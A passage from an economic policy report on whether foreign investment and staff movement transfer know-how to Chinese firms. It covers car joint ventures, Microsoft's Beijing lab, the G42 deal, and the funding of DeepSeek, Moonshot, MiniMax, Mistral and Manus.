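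The knowledge rarely moved through formal sales of technology. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences in the industry, only 27 came from a joint venture. It more likely moved when staff changed jobs. Using LinkedIn profiles, Bai and colleagues found that 27% of workers who left a joint venture for a Chinese car maker went to the venture's partner, compared with the 9% expected if workers moved at random. They estimate that such moves account for 34% of the knowledge transfer and shared suppliers for 14%. These shares are only correlations, since workers may move more between companies that already cooperate closely.

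To estimate how much all this mattered, they assumed that partners closed the same fraction of the quality gap as they did for individual strengths. The partners' cars had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001, while the joint ventures' cars averaged 179 over the whole period:

(498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31 fewer faults per 100 cars

Faults in the partners' cars fell by 375 in total, so the ventures account for 8.3% of the improvement. This share excludes anything the whole industry, including companies without a foreign partner, learned from foreign car makers.

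Those companies did well too.

| Faults per 100 new cars | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 278 | 95 |
| Their Chinese partners' own brands | 508 | 123 |
| Chinese makers without a joint venture | 349 | 133 |

In 2003, Chinese makers without a joint venture appear to have been ahead of those with one, though the averages are rough because they cover only four models in each group. By 2014, the makers without a joint venture were only slightly behind. They could hire people from the joint ventures and buy from the same suppliers without sharing ownership with a foreign company.

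Duarte, summarising the study for Harvard, argues that such modest gains justify safeguards rather than complete disengagement. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, describes another study with a much larger estimate for the whole economy. In that study's model, China's stock of technology would be about 21% smaller without knowledge spillovers from companies with foreign investors. The two figures are compatible because the 8.3% measures only the extra benefit of being a partner. But the 21% estimate relies on data about patent and licence transfers, which were a minor route for knowledge in the car industry.

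Learning from a joint venture was also slow. Partners' cars resembled the ventures' cars only when the venture was more than ten years old. Part of the delay was probably because the Chinese partners launched few brands of their own before the mid-2000s, so they had little to apply the knowledge to. By contrast, an AI engineer who joins a rival with a model already in training could be useful within weeks. An AI developer that releases a major model every six months could not wait ten years.

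### When the owner changes

If knowledge stays with the staff, a company should keep much of it after a foreign owner leaves. In *Foreign Divestment*, Fang, Görg and colleagues (2022) studied 1,085 businesses in China that foreign owners sold to Chinese ones in the mid-2000s. They compared these with businesses that stayed foreign-owned. Foreign owners tended to sell their weaker businesses, so the researchers gave more weight to comparison companies that had seemed just as likely to be sold.

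The businesses applied for about 10% more patents after the sale than they otherwise would have. Applications for invention patents, the most technically demanding kind, rose by 48%. Foshan Chiral Pharmaceuticals, one of the companies Fang and colleagues describe, applied for six patents between 2005 and 2014, all for designs. In the four years after its American owner left, it applied for 26, including 11 for inventions. By then it had moved into traditional Chinese medicine, so some of its new inventions probably owed little to the former owner.

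Taxes may explain much of the increase. The companies lost China's tax breaks for foreign owners but could get new ones if they qualified as high-technology companies, and patents helped them qualify. Fang and colleagues believe the companies really became more inventive, because research spending and sales of new products also rose. But research spending rose by only about 1%, which is little support for such a large increase in invention patents. The safer conclusion is that losing a foreign owner did not stop these companies from inventing. The sale ended further help from the parent company, but the trained staff and equipment could stay.

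*China's Global Ownership* (Bai, Ke and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the car study, examines investment in the other direction, by Chinese investors in foreign companies. It traces the owners of 161,773 companies in 159 countries between 2012 and 2021, including owners who invested through tax havens. After Chinese investors bought into a company, its research spending rose by 6.8% relative to similar companies, but its patenting did not increase and its profitability fell.

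The Chinese buyers' own patents, however, increased sharply after their first purchase in a developed economy. This finding fits the evidence on foreign corporations' stakes in American start-ups and has the same weakness, since the buyers may have been expanding their research at home anyway.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

In 1998, Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft owned it outright, so no Chinese partner could learn from inside the business. But its researchers published much of their work, and many later joined or founded Chinese companies.

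| Researcher | Role at Microsoft | Later role in Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | First head of the laboratory | Founded the AI developer 01.AI in 2023 |
| Wang Jian | Deputy head of the laboratory | Founded Alibaba's cloud business |
| Ma Wei-Ying | Senior manager at the laboratory | Led ByteDance's AI laboratory |
| Sun Jian | Senior researcher | Chief scientist at Megvii, a computer vision company |
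| Zhang Xiangyu | Student researcher | Worked at Megvii, then became chief scientist at StepFun |
| Jiang Daxin | Researcher, later a Microsoft vice president | Founded the AI developer StepFun in 2023 |

StepFun is the closest case to frontier AI, because both its founder and its chief scientist had worked at the laboratory. Daya Guo, who helped develop DeepSeek's R1 model, also trained there as part of his doctorate.

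These careers show that the laboratory employed people who later became important in Chinese AI, but not how much it contributed to their success. The laboratory could choose from China's best graduates, many of whom would have done well elsewhere. Lee left Microsoft 18 years before founding 01.AI and worked for Google in between. A list of famous former employees also leaves out everyone who stayed at Microsoft, moved abroad or joined a company that failed.

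In 2015 Sun, Zhang and two colleagues published the laboratory's best-known invention, a neural network design called ResNet that lets information skip past some layers. This made it practical to train much deeper networks, and large language models now use the same idea. The design spread without anyone changing jobs, because anyone could read the paper. Sun and Zhang could also bring Megvii their experience of making such networks work, including what they had tried and abandoned.

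This transfer depended on employment. Microsoft did not need to own shares in the companies that its former researchers founded or joined, and a ban on buying such shares would not have affected the laboratory. If Microsoft had employed the same people in Seattle, they could have learned the same skills, though fewer of them might have later worked for Chinese companies.

Because Microsoft owned its Beijing laboratory, it could control what the researchers there worked on. In January 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had barred the laboratory from research on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. An owner can restrict future projects in this way, but former employees keep what they learned on earlier ones.

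### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies promised a $1 billion fund to support AI developers in the region.

American officials had worried that G42's links with Chinese companies might give China access to American technology. Before the deal, G42 said it was removing Chinese equipment and had sold its investments in China. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The American side therefore treated the deal partly as a way to stop know-how from spreading further.

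Microsoft's spending on computing in the United Arab Emirates soon exceeded its investment in G42. In November 2025 it published these figures for its spending and plans in the country:

| Billions of US dollars | 2023–2025 | Planned, 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | 1.5 | – |
| Data centres and other capital spending | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Running costs | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.9 |

The shares account for about a tenth of the $15.2 billion total. Microsoft also needed American export licences for its chips. By its own account, it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration, and in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft uses the chips to offer customers in the country models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft and G42 then announced another 200 megawatts of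 data centre capacity, due to start operating before the end of 2026.

Microsoft's $1.5 billion was probably the easiest part of the deal for G42 to replace. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, was already a shareholder. G42 could also build models before Microsoft invested. In 2023 it released Jais, an Arabic and English language model developed with a local university and the American chip company Cerebras. Advanced chips were harder to obtain because they required an American licence, however much Emirati money was available.

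The stake may have made those licences easier to get. Microsoft had a seat on the board and $1.5 billion at risk, so it had both the access and the incentive to check that G42 kept its promises, which may have reassured American officials. If so, the equity mattered because it let Microsoft supervise G42, whereas the Treasury's concern about investment in China is the advice and contacts that come with it.

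But later decisions suggest that a developer could get chips without selling Microsoft a stake. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It gave the same permission to Humain, a Saudi AI company in which Microsoft had no comparable stake. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, so the government could impose conditions directly through its licences. Microsoft's deal may still have helped by showing officials that such an arrangement could work.

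G42 also found American partners that had not invested in it. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres that it would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. G42's staff can learn from such projects how to build and power large data centres. They learn much less about training a frontier model, because a customer can use a model through the cloud without seeing its weights or the code that produced it.

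## How leading AI developers outside the United States were financed

DeepSeek built one of the world's best-known models before it took any money from outside investors, so a developer can get close to the frontier without foreign venture capital. Such capital might still have helped DeepSeek get there sooner, and a founder with less money of his own might not have got there without it.

Other leading developers outside the United States relied on outside investors from the start.

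| Company | Main early investors | Founders' earlier work or study | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | High-Flyer | Chips that High-Flyer had bought, and later ones |
| Moonshot | Chinese venture firms, then Alibaba | Carnegie Mellon University, Google, Meta | Rented in China and abroad |
| Z.ai | Chinese venture firms, city governments, internet companies | Tsinghua University | Mostly rented, some of it on Huawei chips |
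| MiniMax | Chinese venture firms, a game company, Alibaba | SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company | Rented from cloud companies |
| Mistral | American venture firms, then ASML | Google DeepMind, Meta | Rented, with its own data centre planned |
| Manus | Chinese venture firms and Tencent, then Benchmark | Chinese software start-ups | Runs mainly on other companies' models |

Manus is in a separate group because it sells products built on models that others trained. But it is the clearest recent case of an American venture firm backing a Chinese AI start-up, and both governments intervened.

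### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the fund where he made his fortune using machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States barred from export to China in October 2022. DeepSeek therefore began with computing power that other start-ups had to rent, and with engineers who knew how to run it.

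High-Flyer was an extremely active investor in DeepSeek. It supplied money, chips and staff, and the same man controlled both companies. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a developer can do without foreign investors, but not that it can do without an investor's active help.

Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that a company that put research first would struggle to raise venture capital, because venture firms wanted products they could sell soon. In another interview a year later, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Liang was making the bottleneck argument and was in a position to know, although a founder who owns a hedge fund is not typical. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

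DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026 at over $7 billion, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Liang himself put in a controlling share, and the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Investors who join on those terms can advise Liang but cannot force him to follow their advice.

A much larger round followed in November. Company records show that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, which puts the company's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, but the stake gives a good estimate:

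17.3% × 615.5 billion yuan ≈ 106 billion yuan

That amount is close to the 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.7 billion) in earlier press reports. CSET counted a total of $40.2 billion raised from 2015 to 2021 in Chinese AI funding rounds that included an American investor. DeepSeek raised more than a third as much in one round, from investors who were nearly all Chinese companies and funds.

Tencent and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money, and China Mobile and a company under Citic Securities about 7.7% each. Some of these investors might also be able to provide computing power that an American venture firm could not, since China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres and Tencent has a cloud business. The records do not show whether they have agreed to do so.

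The records also don't show who funds the financial investors. These included IDG Capital, which grew out of an American company's venture business in China, and several other firms that have raised money from foreigners. Any foreign limited partners in their funds would not appear in a list of DeepSeek's shareholders.

Both funding rounds came after DeepSeek was famous, so they cannot explain how it became good. They are better evidence about whether domestic funding can replace American investment. An established Chinese developer can now raise far more at home than most American venture investments would provide, but an unknown one with no product may not be able to.

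### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and did research at Google and Meta. In 2019 he was a lead author of two influential papers on language models. He started Moonshot in China in 2023.

Moonshot is a less clear case than DeepSeek because its first funding included the $30 million from Sequoia's Chinese arm, which had not yet separated from the American firm. Moonshot had no product yet, and venture investors seem to help most at that stage. But ZhenFund, a Chinese venture firm, also invested early, and a founder with Yang's record could probably have found other investors.

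According to its accounts, Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024, about 27 times what Sequoia's Chinese arm had invested. Press reports say much of this came as credits for Alibaba's cloud service. If so, the investment gave Moonshot computing power directly, whereas with the same amount in cash from a venture fund, Moonshot would have had to find the chips itself. IDG Capital led a further $500 million round at the end of 2025.

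The most visible American contribution to Moonshot is Yang's training. He received it before anyone invested in the company, so a rule on investment would not have prevented it. Some of what he learned is in published papers, but he also learned how to run research at a large laboratory.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a Tsinghua professor who led work on Wudao, an early Chinese language model. Its shareholders include Alibaba and funds backed by the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai, according to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. The United States put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company had helped modernise China's armed forces.

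Z.ai took some foreign venture money from Saudi Arabia. In 2024, Prosperity7, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a round of about $400 million as a minority investor. This suggests that when American investors stay away, other foreign investors may take their place alongside Chinese ones. Prosperity7 probably couldn't teach Z.ai's Tsinghua researchers much about language models, but it could have introduced them to Saudi customers.

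Yan Junjie earned his degrees in China and became a vice-president of SenseTime before founding MiniMax. His early backers included the game company miHoYo and the venture firms IDG Capital and Hillhouse, and Alibaba led a large round in 2024. It is hard to assign venture money a nationality. Hillhouse's founder, for example, is Chinese, but he started the firm in 2005 with $20 million from Yale University's endowment. If an American endowment had a stake in the Hillhouse fund that bought MiniMax's shares, it helped finance MiniMax without choosing the company itself.

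According to its prospectus, MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 outside mainland China. Market access is one of the intangible benefits on the Treasury's list, and MiniMax gained much of it on its own, through apps that people abroad could download.

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai raised about HK$4.3 billion ($560 million), and MiniMax raised about HK$4.8 billion ($620 million), nearly twice what it had spent in the first nine months of 2025. More than half of the shares MiniMax sold in the offering went to "cornerstone" investors, who agree beforehand to buy a fixed amount and usually to hold it for six months. They included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, and Mirae Asset, a South Korean financial group.

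These foreign buyers gave MiniMax new money and almost nothing else. Under Hong Kong's rules, a cornerstone investor gets a guaranteed allocation of shares but no board seat or other special benefit. Their investment hardly matters under the Treasury's theory, but it matters a lot if capital of any kind speeds development, because MiniMax could spend all of it, after fees, on computing power.

If a foreign fund had not bought shares in Z.ai or MiniMax, other investors probably would have. Individual investors in Hong Kong ordered more than 1,100 times the number of Z.ai shares first set aside for them, and more than 1,800 times the number for MiniMax. These figures exaggerate demand, since people borrow to place large orders when they expect to receive only a few shares. Even so, the absence of one foreign fund would hardly have affected either company.

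A listing also reduces earlier investors' formal control. Hong Kong generally requires special rights, such as a veto over major decisions or the right to name a director, to end when a company lists. A venture firm that had such rights in MiniMax keeps only its shareholder votes, and the founder's shares carry extra votes. The firm can still advise Yan, if he wants it to.

### Mistral

Mistral, a French company, had the most American venture capital backing of these developers but is not the strongest of them, which suggests that such backing is not decisive. American firms led three of its early rounds. Lightspeed led the first, of €105 million, in June 2023, when Mistral was about four weeks old. Andreessen Horowitz led a €385 million round that December, and one of its partners, Anjney Midha, joined the board. General Catalyst led a €600 million round of shares and debt in 2024.

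Mistral's founders already knew how to train language models. Arthur Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, where he helped write a 2022 paper on how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on the first Llama model at Meta's Paris laboratory. Mistral published its first model in September 2023, three months after the Lightspeed round, so an investor had little time to teach them anything technical.

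American companies had paid for much of that experience as employers. Meta opened its Paris laboratory in 2015, and Google's ownership of DeepMind also brought research jobs to the city. People took their skills with them when they left, as they had at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Mistral therefore got know-how from American companies' laboratories, and its money came from a different kind of American investment.

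Mistral's investors may have made a large difference. When it raised its first round in 2023, the company was four weeks old and had no product, so it needed investors willing to take a risk, and European venture firms seldom invest that much. French investors, including the state bank Bpifrance, joined the round, but they probably would not have supplied the whole sum as quickly. The substitution rate, meaning the share of the money that other investors would have supplied anyway, was probably lower for Mistral in 2023 than for DeepSeek in 2026.

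By comparison, the German developer Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of funding in November 2023, led by German companies such as Bosch and the owner of the Lidl supermarkets. Much of it was research money and promised orders rather than payment for shares. By the following autumn, Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build large general-purpose models. American venture investors might have pushed it to continue or made it stop sooner, but it is impossible to tell which by comparing only two companies.

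Mistral got computing power from several sources. It thanked the American cloud company CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for help with its first model. In 2024 Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral and began offering the company's models on its cloud. In 2025 Mistral announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which it could buy without an American licence.

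The Dutch company ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025. It put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion round for about 11% of the company, and its finance chief took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which is advisory. ASML said it wanted to use Mistral's models in its own products and research. Its engineers' expertise is in optics and precision machinery, so most of the AI knowledge probably flows from Mistral to ASML, while Mistral gains money and a demanding customer.

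### How close their models are

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The ranking of Chinese developers changes quickly. In October 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked MiniMax's M2 first among models with downloadable weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking overtook it within two weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July 2026.

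When Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, it ranked sixth among models with downloadable weights, behind models from several Chinese developers. The ranking comes from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Mistral had raised less than €3 billion in total by the time of the release.

Popularity is a less reliable guide to quality, since people choose Chinese models partly because they are cheap or free. Wang notes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that in February 2026, Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on the model marketplace OpenRouter. In March they accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

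Mistral, the company with the most American venture capital, is thus further from the frontier than several with little or none. Active American investors are therefore not enough to keep a developer at the frontier, even when it can buy chips freely. The comparison does not show that American investors held Mistral back, because China has more AI engineers than France, a larger home market and richer technology companies.

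A list of leading developers also leaves out the failures. Wang counts at least 130 large language models in China by mid-2023, and many of the companies that built them have since shut down or changed business. One of them, 01.AI, stopped training the largest models in early 2025. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had run Google's business in China and his own venture firm, so the company already had about as much managerial experience and as many contacts as an investor could offer. A fair test would compare the investors of the companies that survived with those of the companies that gave up.

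### Benchmark's investment in Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as researching a market or building a website. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company raised about $10 million from Tencent and HSG, Sequoia's former Chinese arm, at a valuation of about $100 million.

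Manus became famous in March 2025 through a demonstration video. In April, the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million round that valued the company at about $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025). The new investors together got about 15% of the company (75 ÷ 500). *Meta just bought Manus, an AI startup everyone has been talking about* reports that Chetan Puttagunta, a Benchmark partner, joined the board. Under the Treasury's theory, it is risky for an American investor to lead a round in a young Chinese AI company and take a board seat, as Benchmark did.

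Benchmark's public statements about the help it gives are general. When Puttagunta joined the firm, a post on the blog Above the Crowd (2018) praised his "crisp, well reasoned advice" and said that chief executives called him first. The companies named in the post, including MongoDB and Elastic, sell software to businesses. Experience with such companies would help Manus with pricing and sales, but much less with training a model.

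Benchmark also has no analysts and no separate staff to support its companies, according to the editor of a transcript of two partners' interview with Turpentine VC (2023). Whatever help Manus got must therefore have come largely from Puttagunta and the other partners. Benchmark declined to comment when journalists asked about the investment in May 2025. Little is publicly known about what it did for Manus in particular, while the dispute is much better documented.

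### The Treasury's inquiry and the move to Singapore

Other investors objected at once, including Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund, another American venture firm, who said "You're just investing into your enemy", according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). Republican senators also criticised the deal. The Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the new outbound investment rule covered the investment and, if not, why not, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

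Benchmark's lawyers had told it that the rule did not apply. They said Manus was a "wrapper", a product built around existing models. It used Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba's models and possibly others, and only fine-tuned some of them, which means giving a finished model extra training for a particular job. They also said Manus was not really a Chinese company, because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, it had staff in four countries, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China.

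The second argument is a weak guide to where know-how ends up, because registering a company in the Cayman Islands does not move its engineers. The first is stronger, because a company that does not train large models can contribute little to the most expensive part of frontier AI. Even so, Manus's engineers were learning how to get a model to complete long, complicated tasks, which is also valuable. Its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had also published his own models in an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1, but had given up partly for lack of money.

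Semafor's reporter doubted that $75 million could achieve much in AI research. That is about half of what MiniMax spent on computing for research and training in nine months of 2025. So Manus could have used the money to improve its agent, but not to train a model that competed with the best.

Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review. The rule proposed in October 2026 counts agent software as an AI system, so it would no longer be possible to argue that such software falls outside that category.

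Soon after the Benchmark round, Butterfly Effect's leaders discussed a new headquarters abroad and a complete split between their Chinese and foreign businesses, The Information reported. The company moved from China to Singapore that summer. It took about 40 core engineers and let go of the rest of its roughly 120 employees, according to Capacity.

If Benchmark's money encouraged Manus to leave China, the investment moved AI engineers out of the country, the opposite of what its critics feared. But Manus had other reasons to leave, since it sold mostly to foreigners and depended on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. The 80 or so people who lost their jobs could also take what they knew to other Chinese companies.

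### The sale to Meta and its reversal

In late December 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. At that price, Benchmark's shares were worth about four times what it had paid eight months earlier. Meta said Manus would have "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and would stop operating in China (Fortune, 2025).

Manus's value had risen very fast, but Benchmark probably deserves little of the credit. Meta was spending heavily to catch up in AI, and had paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI that June. Puttagunta may have helped to find the buyer or negotiate the price, which would have benefited the shareholders without improving the agent.

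Chinese officials began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus soon after it was announced. In April 2026 they blocked the deal on national security grounds, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, ordered Meta, which already owned the company, to undo the purchase. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the order reflected China's efforts to keep American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property.

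US officials had worried that an American investor would bring know-how to Manus, while Chinese officials worried that an American owner would take it away. Both could have been right, since a board member mostly gives advice while a buyer gets the engineers and the code. Meta had owned Manus for only about four months by then, but engineers can explain how an agent works in that time.

Undoing a completed purchase is difficult. Benchmark had already passed the proceeds to its own investors, The Information reported. Frank Aquila, a mergers lawyer, thought Meta would struggle to recover money from Manus's former shareholders. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026).

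The Business Times reported in *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) that Manus's early Chinese investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were taking part in a plan to buy the company back from Meta for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture registered in China. In *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, Dina (2026) reported that Tencent was in talks in July to become the largest shareholder.

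On 11 August Manus told users it was returning to independence and would delete some data they had created since the sale. The founders had taken back control by the start of September and called the company an "independent agent lab", but its future ownership was still unsettled, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

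Meta's $2 billion went to Manus's shareholders, whereas the $75 million round gave the company money to spend on engineers and computing power.

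## What happened when American capital left China

Benchmark's investment in Manus was unusual, because most American venture investors had left China by 2025. Their investment there fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, a ten-year low, according to Rhodium Group figures in The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money*. Chinese developers came close to the frontier anyway. The withdrawal is only a rough natural experiment on whether they needed American investors, because China's regulations, economy and chip supply changed at about the same time.

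### When the money left

Wang reports that funding rounds with a foreign investor fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Like CSET's figures, these count the full value of a round even if the foreign investor supplied a small part of it. Two reports from the data company PitchBook also count whole rounds. *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023) covers rounds with an American investor, and *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng, 2026) covers all venture investment in Chinese AI.

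| Billions of US dollars | Rounds with an American investor, all industries | Rounds with an American investor, AI | All AI rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48.5 | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| 2019 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| 2020 | 35.6 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 2021 | 45.4 | 8.5 | 23.3 |
| 2022 | 14.5 | 2.6 | 12.1 |
| 2023 | 3.2 (to 12 July) | 0.3 (to 12 July) | 7.8 |
| 2024 | – | – | 11.0 |
| 2025 | – | – | 10.5 |
| 2026 (to 12 April) | – | – | 9.1 |

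The totals are approximate. For example, PitchBook lists a $700 million DeepSeek round in August 2025, but DeepSeek reportedly closed its first outside round in June 2026.

American investment first dropped in 2019, to less than $4 billion, according to a Rhodium estimate reported in Park's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*. At the time, Rhodium put the 2018 figure at $17.4 billion, which is higher than its later estimate. But in 2021 American investors took part in 1,081 Chinese deals, more than in any other year since 2015, and the lasting fall came only in 2022. The table's dollar total is higher for 2018 than for 2021 only because it includes a $14 billion round by the payments company Ant Group.

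Most of the American rules came after investment had fallen. President Biden signed his order in August 2023, when investment was already down 91% by Rhodium's figures, and the restrictions took effect in January 2025. Some investors left early because they expected rules. Wang reports that many firms separated from their Chinese businesses or shrank them before the restrictions began. But the rules cannot explain most of the decline, because it had largely happened before anyone knew what the rules would contain.

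Investment kept falling after 2022. Funding rounds that included an American venture firm raised $3.93 billion in 2023 and $280 million in the first quarter of 2024, according to S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024). An online clothing company raised about half of the 2023 total in a single round. According to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025), American investors supplied less than 2% (under $140 million) of the $6.9 billion that Chinese start-ups raised in one quarter in early 2025, down from more than 20% in 2017 and 2018.

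The closest figures for 2026 cover all foreign investors in Chinese AI. Tng found that rounds with foreign investors made up 3.7% of the total value in 2023, 7.1% in 2025 and 21.6% in the first months of 2026. Foreigners took part in only 2.9% of the 2026 deals, so one large round could explain the jump without a broad return of foreign investors. The smart glasses maker Rokid raised $2 billion in January, 22% of the total for the period, but Tng does not list its investors.

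Part of the withdrawal was also a change in how investments were classified. Tng puts the peak foreign share of AI investment at no more than about 10%, whereas the figures in the table give an American share of 42% in 2018 (7.6 ÷ 17.9). The two differ probably because Navas and Gao count American firms' Chinese offices as American. When Sequoia's Chinese arm became the independent HongShan, its investments no longer counted as American under any definition, but the same people could go on making them.

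American-headquartered firms raised $11.0 billion for their China funds in 2022, more than in any other year since 2015. Much of it must have gone to Sequoia's Chinese arm, because fundraising by the other firms had been declining since 2018. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, committed $48 million to two of Sequoia's China funds that year. Venture funds usually invest their money over several years, so some American savings probably kept reaching Chinese start-ups after American venture firms had left.

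### Who replaced it

State-affiliated investors already provided just under 79% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2021, and more than 90% in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). Because the total was shrinking, the state may have supplied less money even as its share grew. If the total had halved, for example, the state would have supplied about 45 yuan in 2025 for every 79 it supplied in 2021.

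Technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also invested more, especially in AI. Some foreign investors came from elsewhere, including the Gulf. More recently, foreign venture firms have begun to partner with Chinese local government funds instead of investing from dollar funds abroad, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*.

To see whether these investors filled the gap, we can look at AI rounds without an American investor. These raised $14.8 billion in 2021 (23.3 − 8.5) and $9.5 billion in 2022 (12.1 − 2.6). If we treat the whole change as a response to the Americans' departure, we get:

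Substitution rate = (9.5 − 14.8) ÷ (8.5 − 2.6) ≈ −90%

For every dollar lost from rounds with Americans, another 90 cents was lost from rounds without them. Something else probably drove both groups of investors away, so this ratio is not a good estimate of what a ban would do. Still, Chinese AI start-ups as a group did not make up the lost money within a year, or soon afterwards. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reports that by September 2024 Chinese start-ups in all industries had raised $26 billion that year, more than 82% below the 2021 peak, and that funds that invest in yuan had cut back too.

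AI funding recovered strongly in 2026, but unevenly. DeepSeek's November round, at about $15.7 billion, was larger than all the venture investment PitchBook counted in Chinese AI in 2025. But early-stage funding fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. Other investors therefore seem to have replaced much of the American capital for developers that were already famous, but much less of it for young companies, which venture investors help most.

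### What government funds did in the trade war

Chen, Gong and Li (2022) studied how Chinese state funds behave when private investors pull back, in *Coming to the Rescue*. In July 2018 the United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods. Chen and colleagues compared the industries the tariffs hit hardest, such as electronics and machinery, with others, such as food and textiles. Their data cover 5,518 yuan venture funds that invested in manufacturers. They classed a fund as a government fund if the state held at least 20% of it.

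A private fund's chance of investing in the hardest-hit industries in a given quarter fell by about two percentage points relative to the other industries, a large drop given that the average chance was 2.6%. For government funds it fell by about half a point, which is not statistically significant. The companies that government funds backed became less likely to list on a stock market by about as much as the others, so better prospects of selling their shares do not explain why government funds stayed.

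Government funds held steady but did not expand to replace the private money that new companies lost. They made fewer first investments in new companies while continuing to fund companies that already had venture money, especially those with more patents. As a result, existing venture-backed companies in the hardest-hit industries were not significantly less likely to raise another round.

Government money may also have encouraged companies to invent more. In the hardest-hit industries, companies' patent applications rose more in places where government funds had been more active before the trade war. Chen and colleagues think companies were competing for state money by showing how inventive they were, but concede that some of the patents may have had little economic value.

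The study is about tariffs on manufacturers, not foreign investors leaving AI companies, but the pattern it found in 2018 and 2019 resembles what happened in AI after 2021, when large established companies raised money more easily than new ones.

### Government money in AI companies

*Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by Stanford University's SCCEI of research by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, reports that Chinese government venture funds invested $912 billion over about a decade, 23% of it in AI-related companies. The AI share, about $210 billion, is far more than Americans ever invested in Chinese AI. But the definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include 1.4 million companies. PitchBook counts only $127 billion of investment in Chinese AI from all investors between 2016 and 2025, so much of the government money must have gone to companies that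 PitchBook leaves out.

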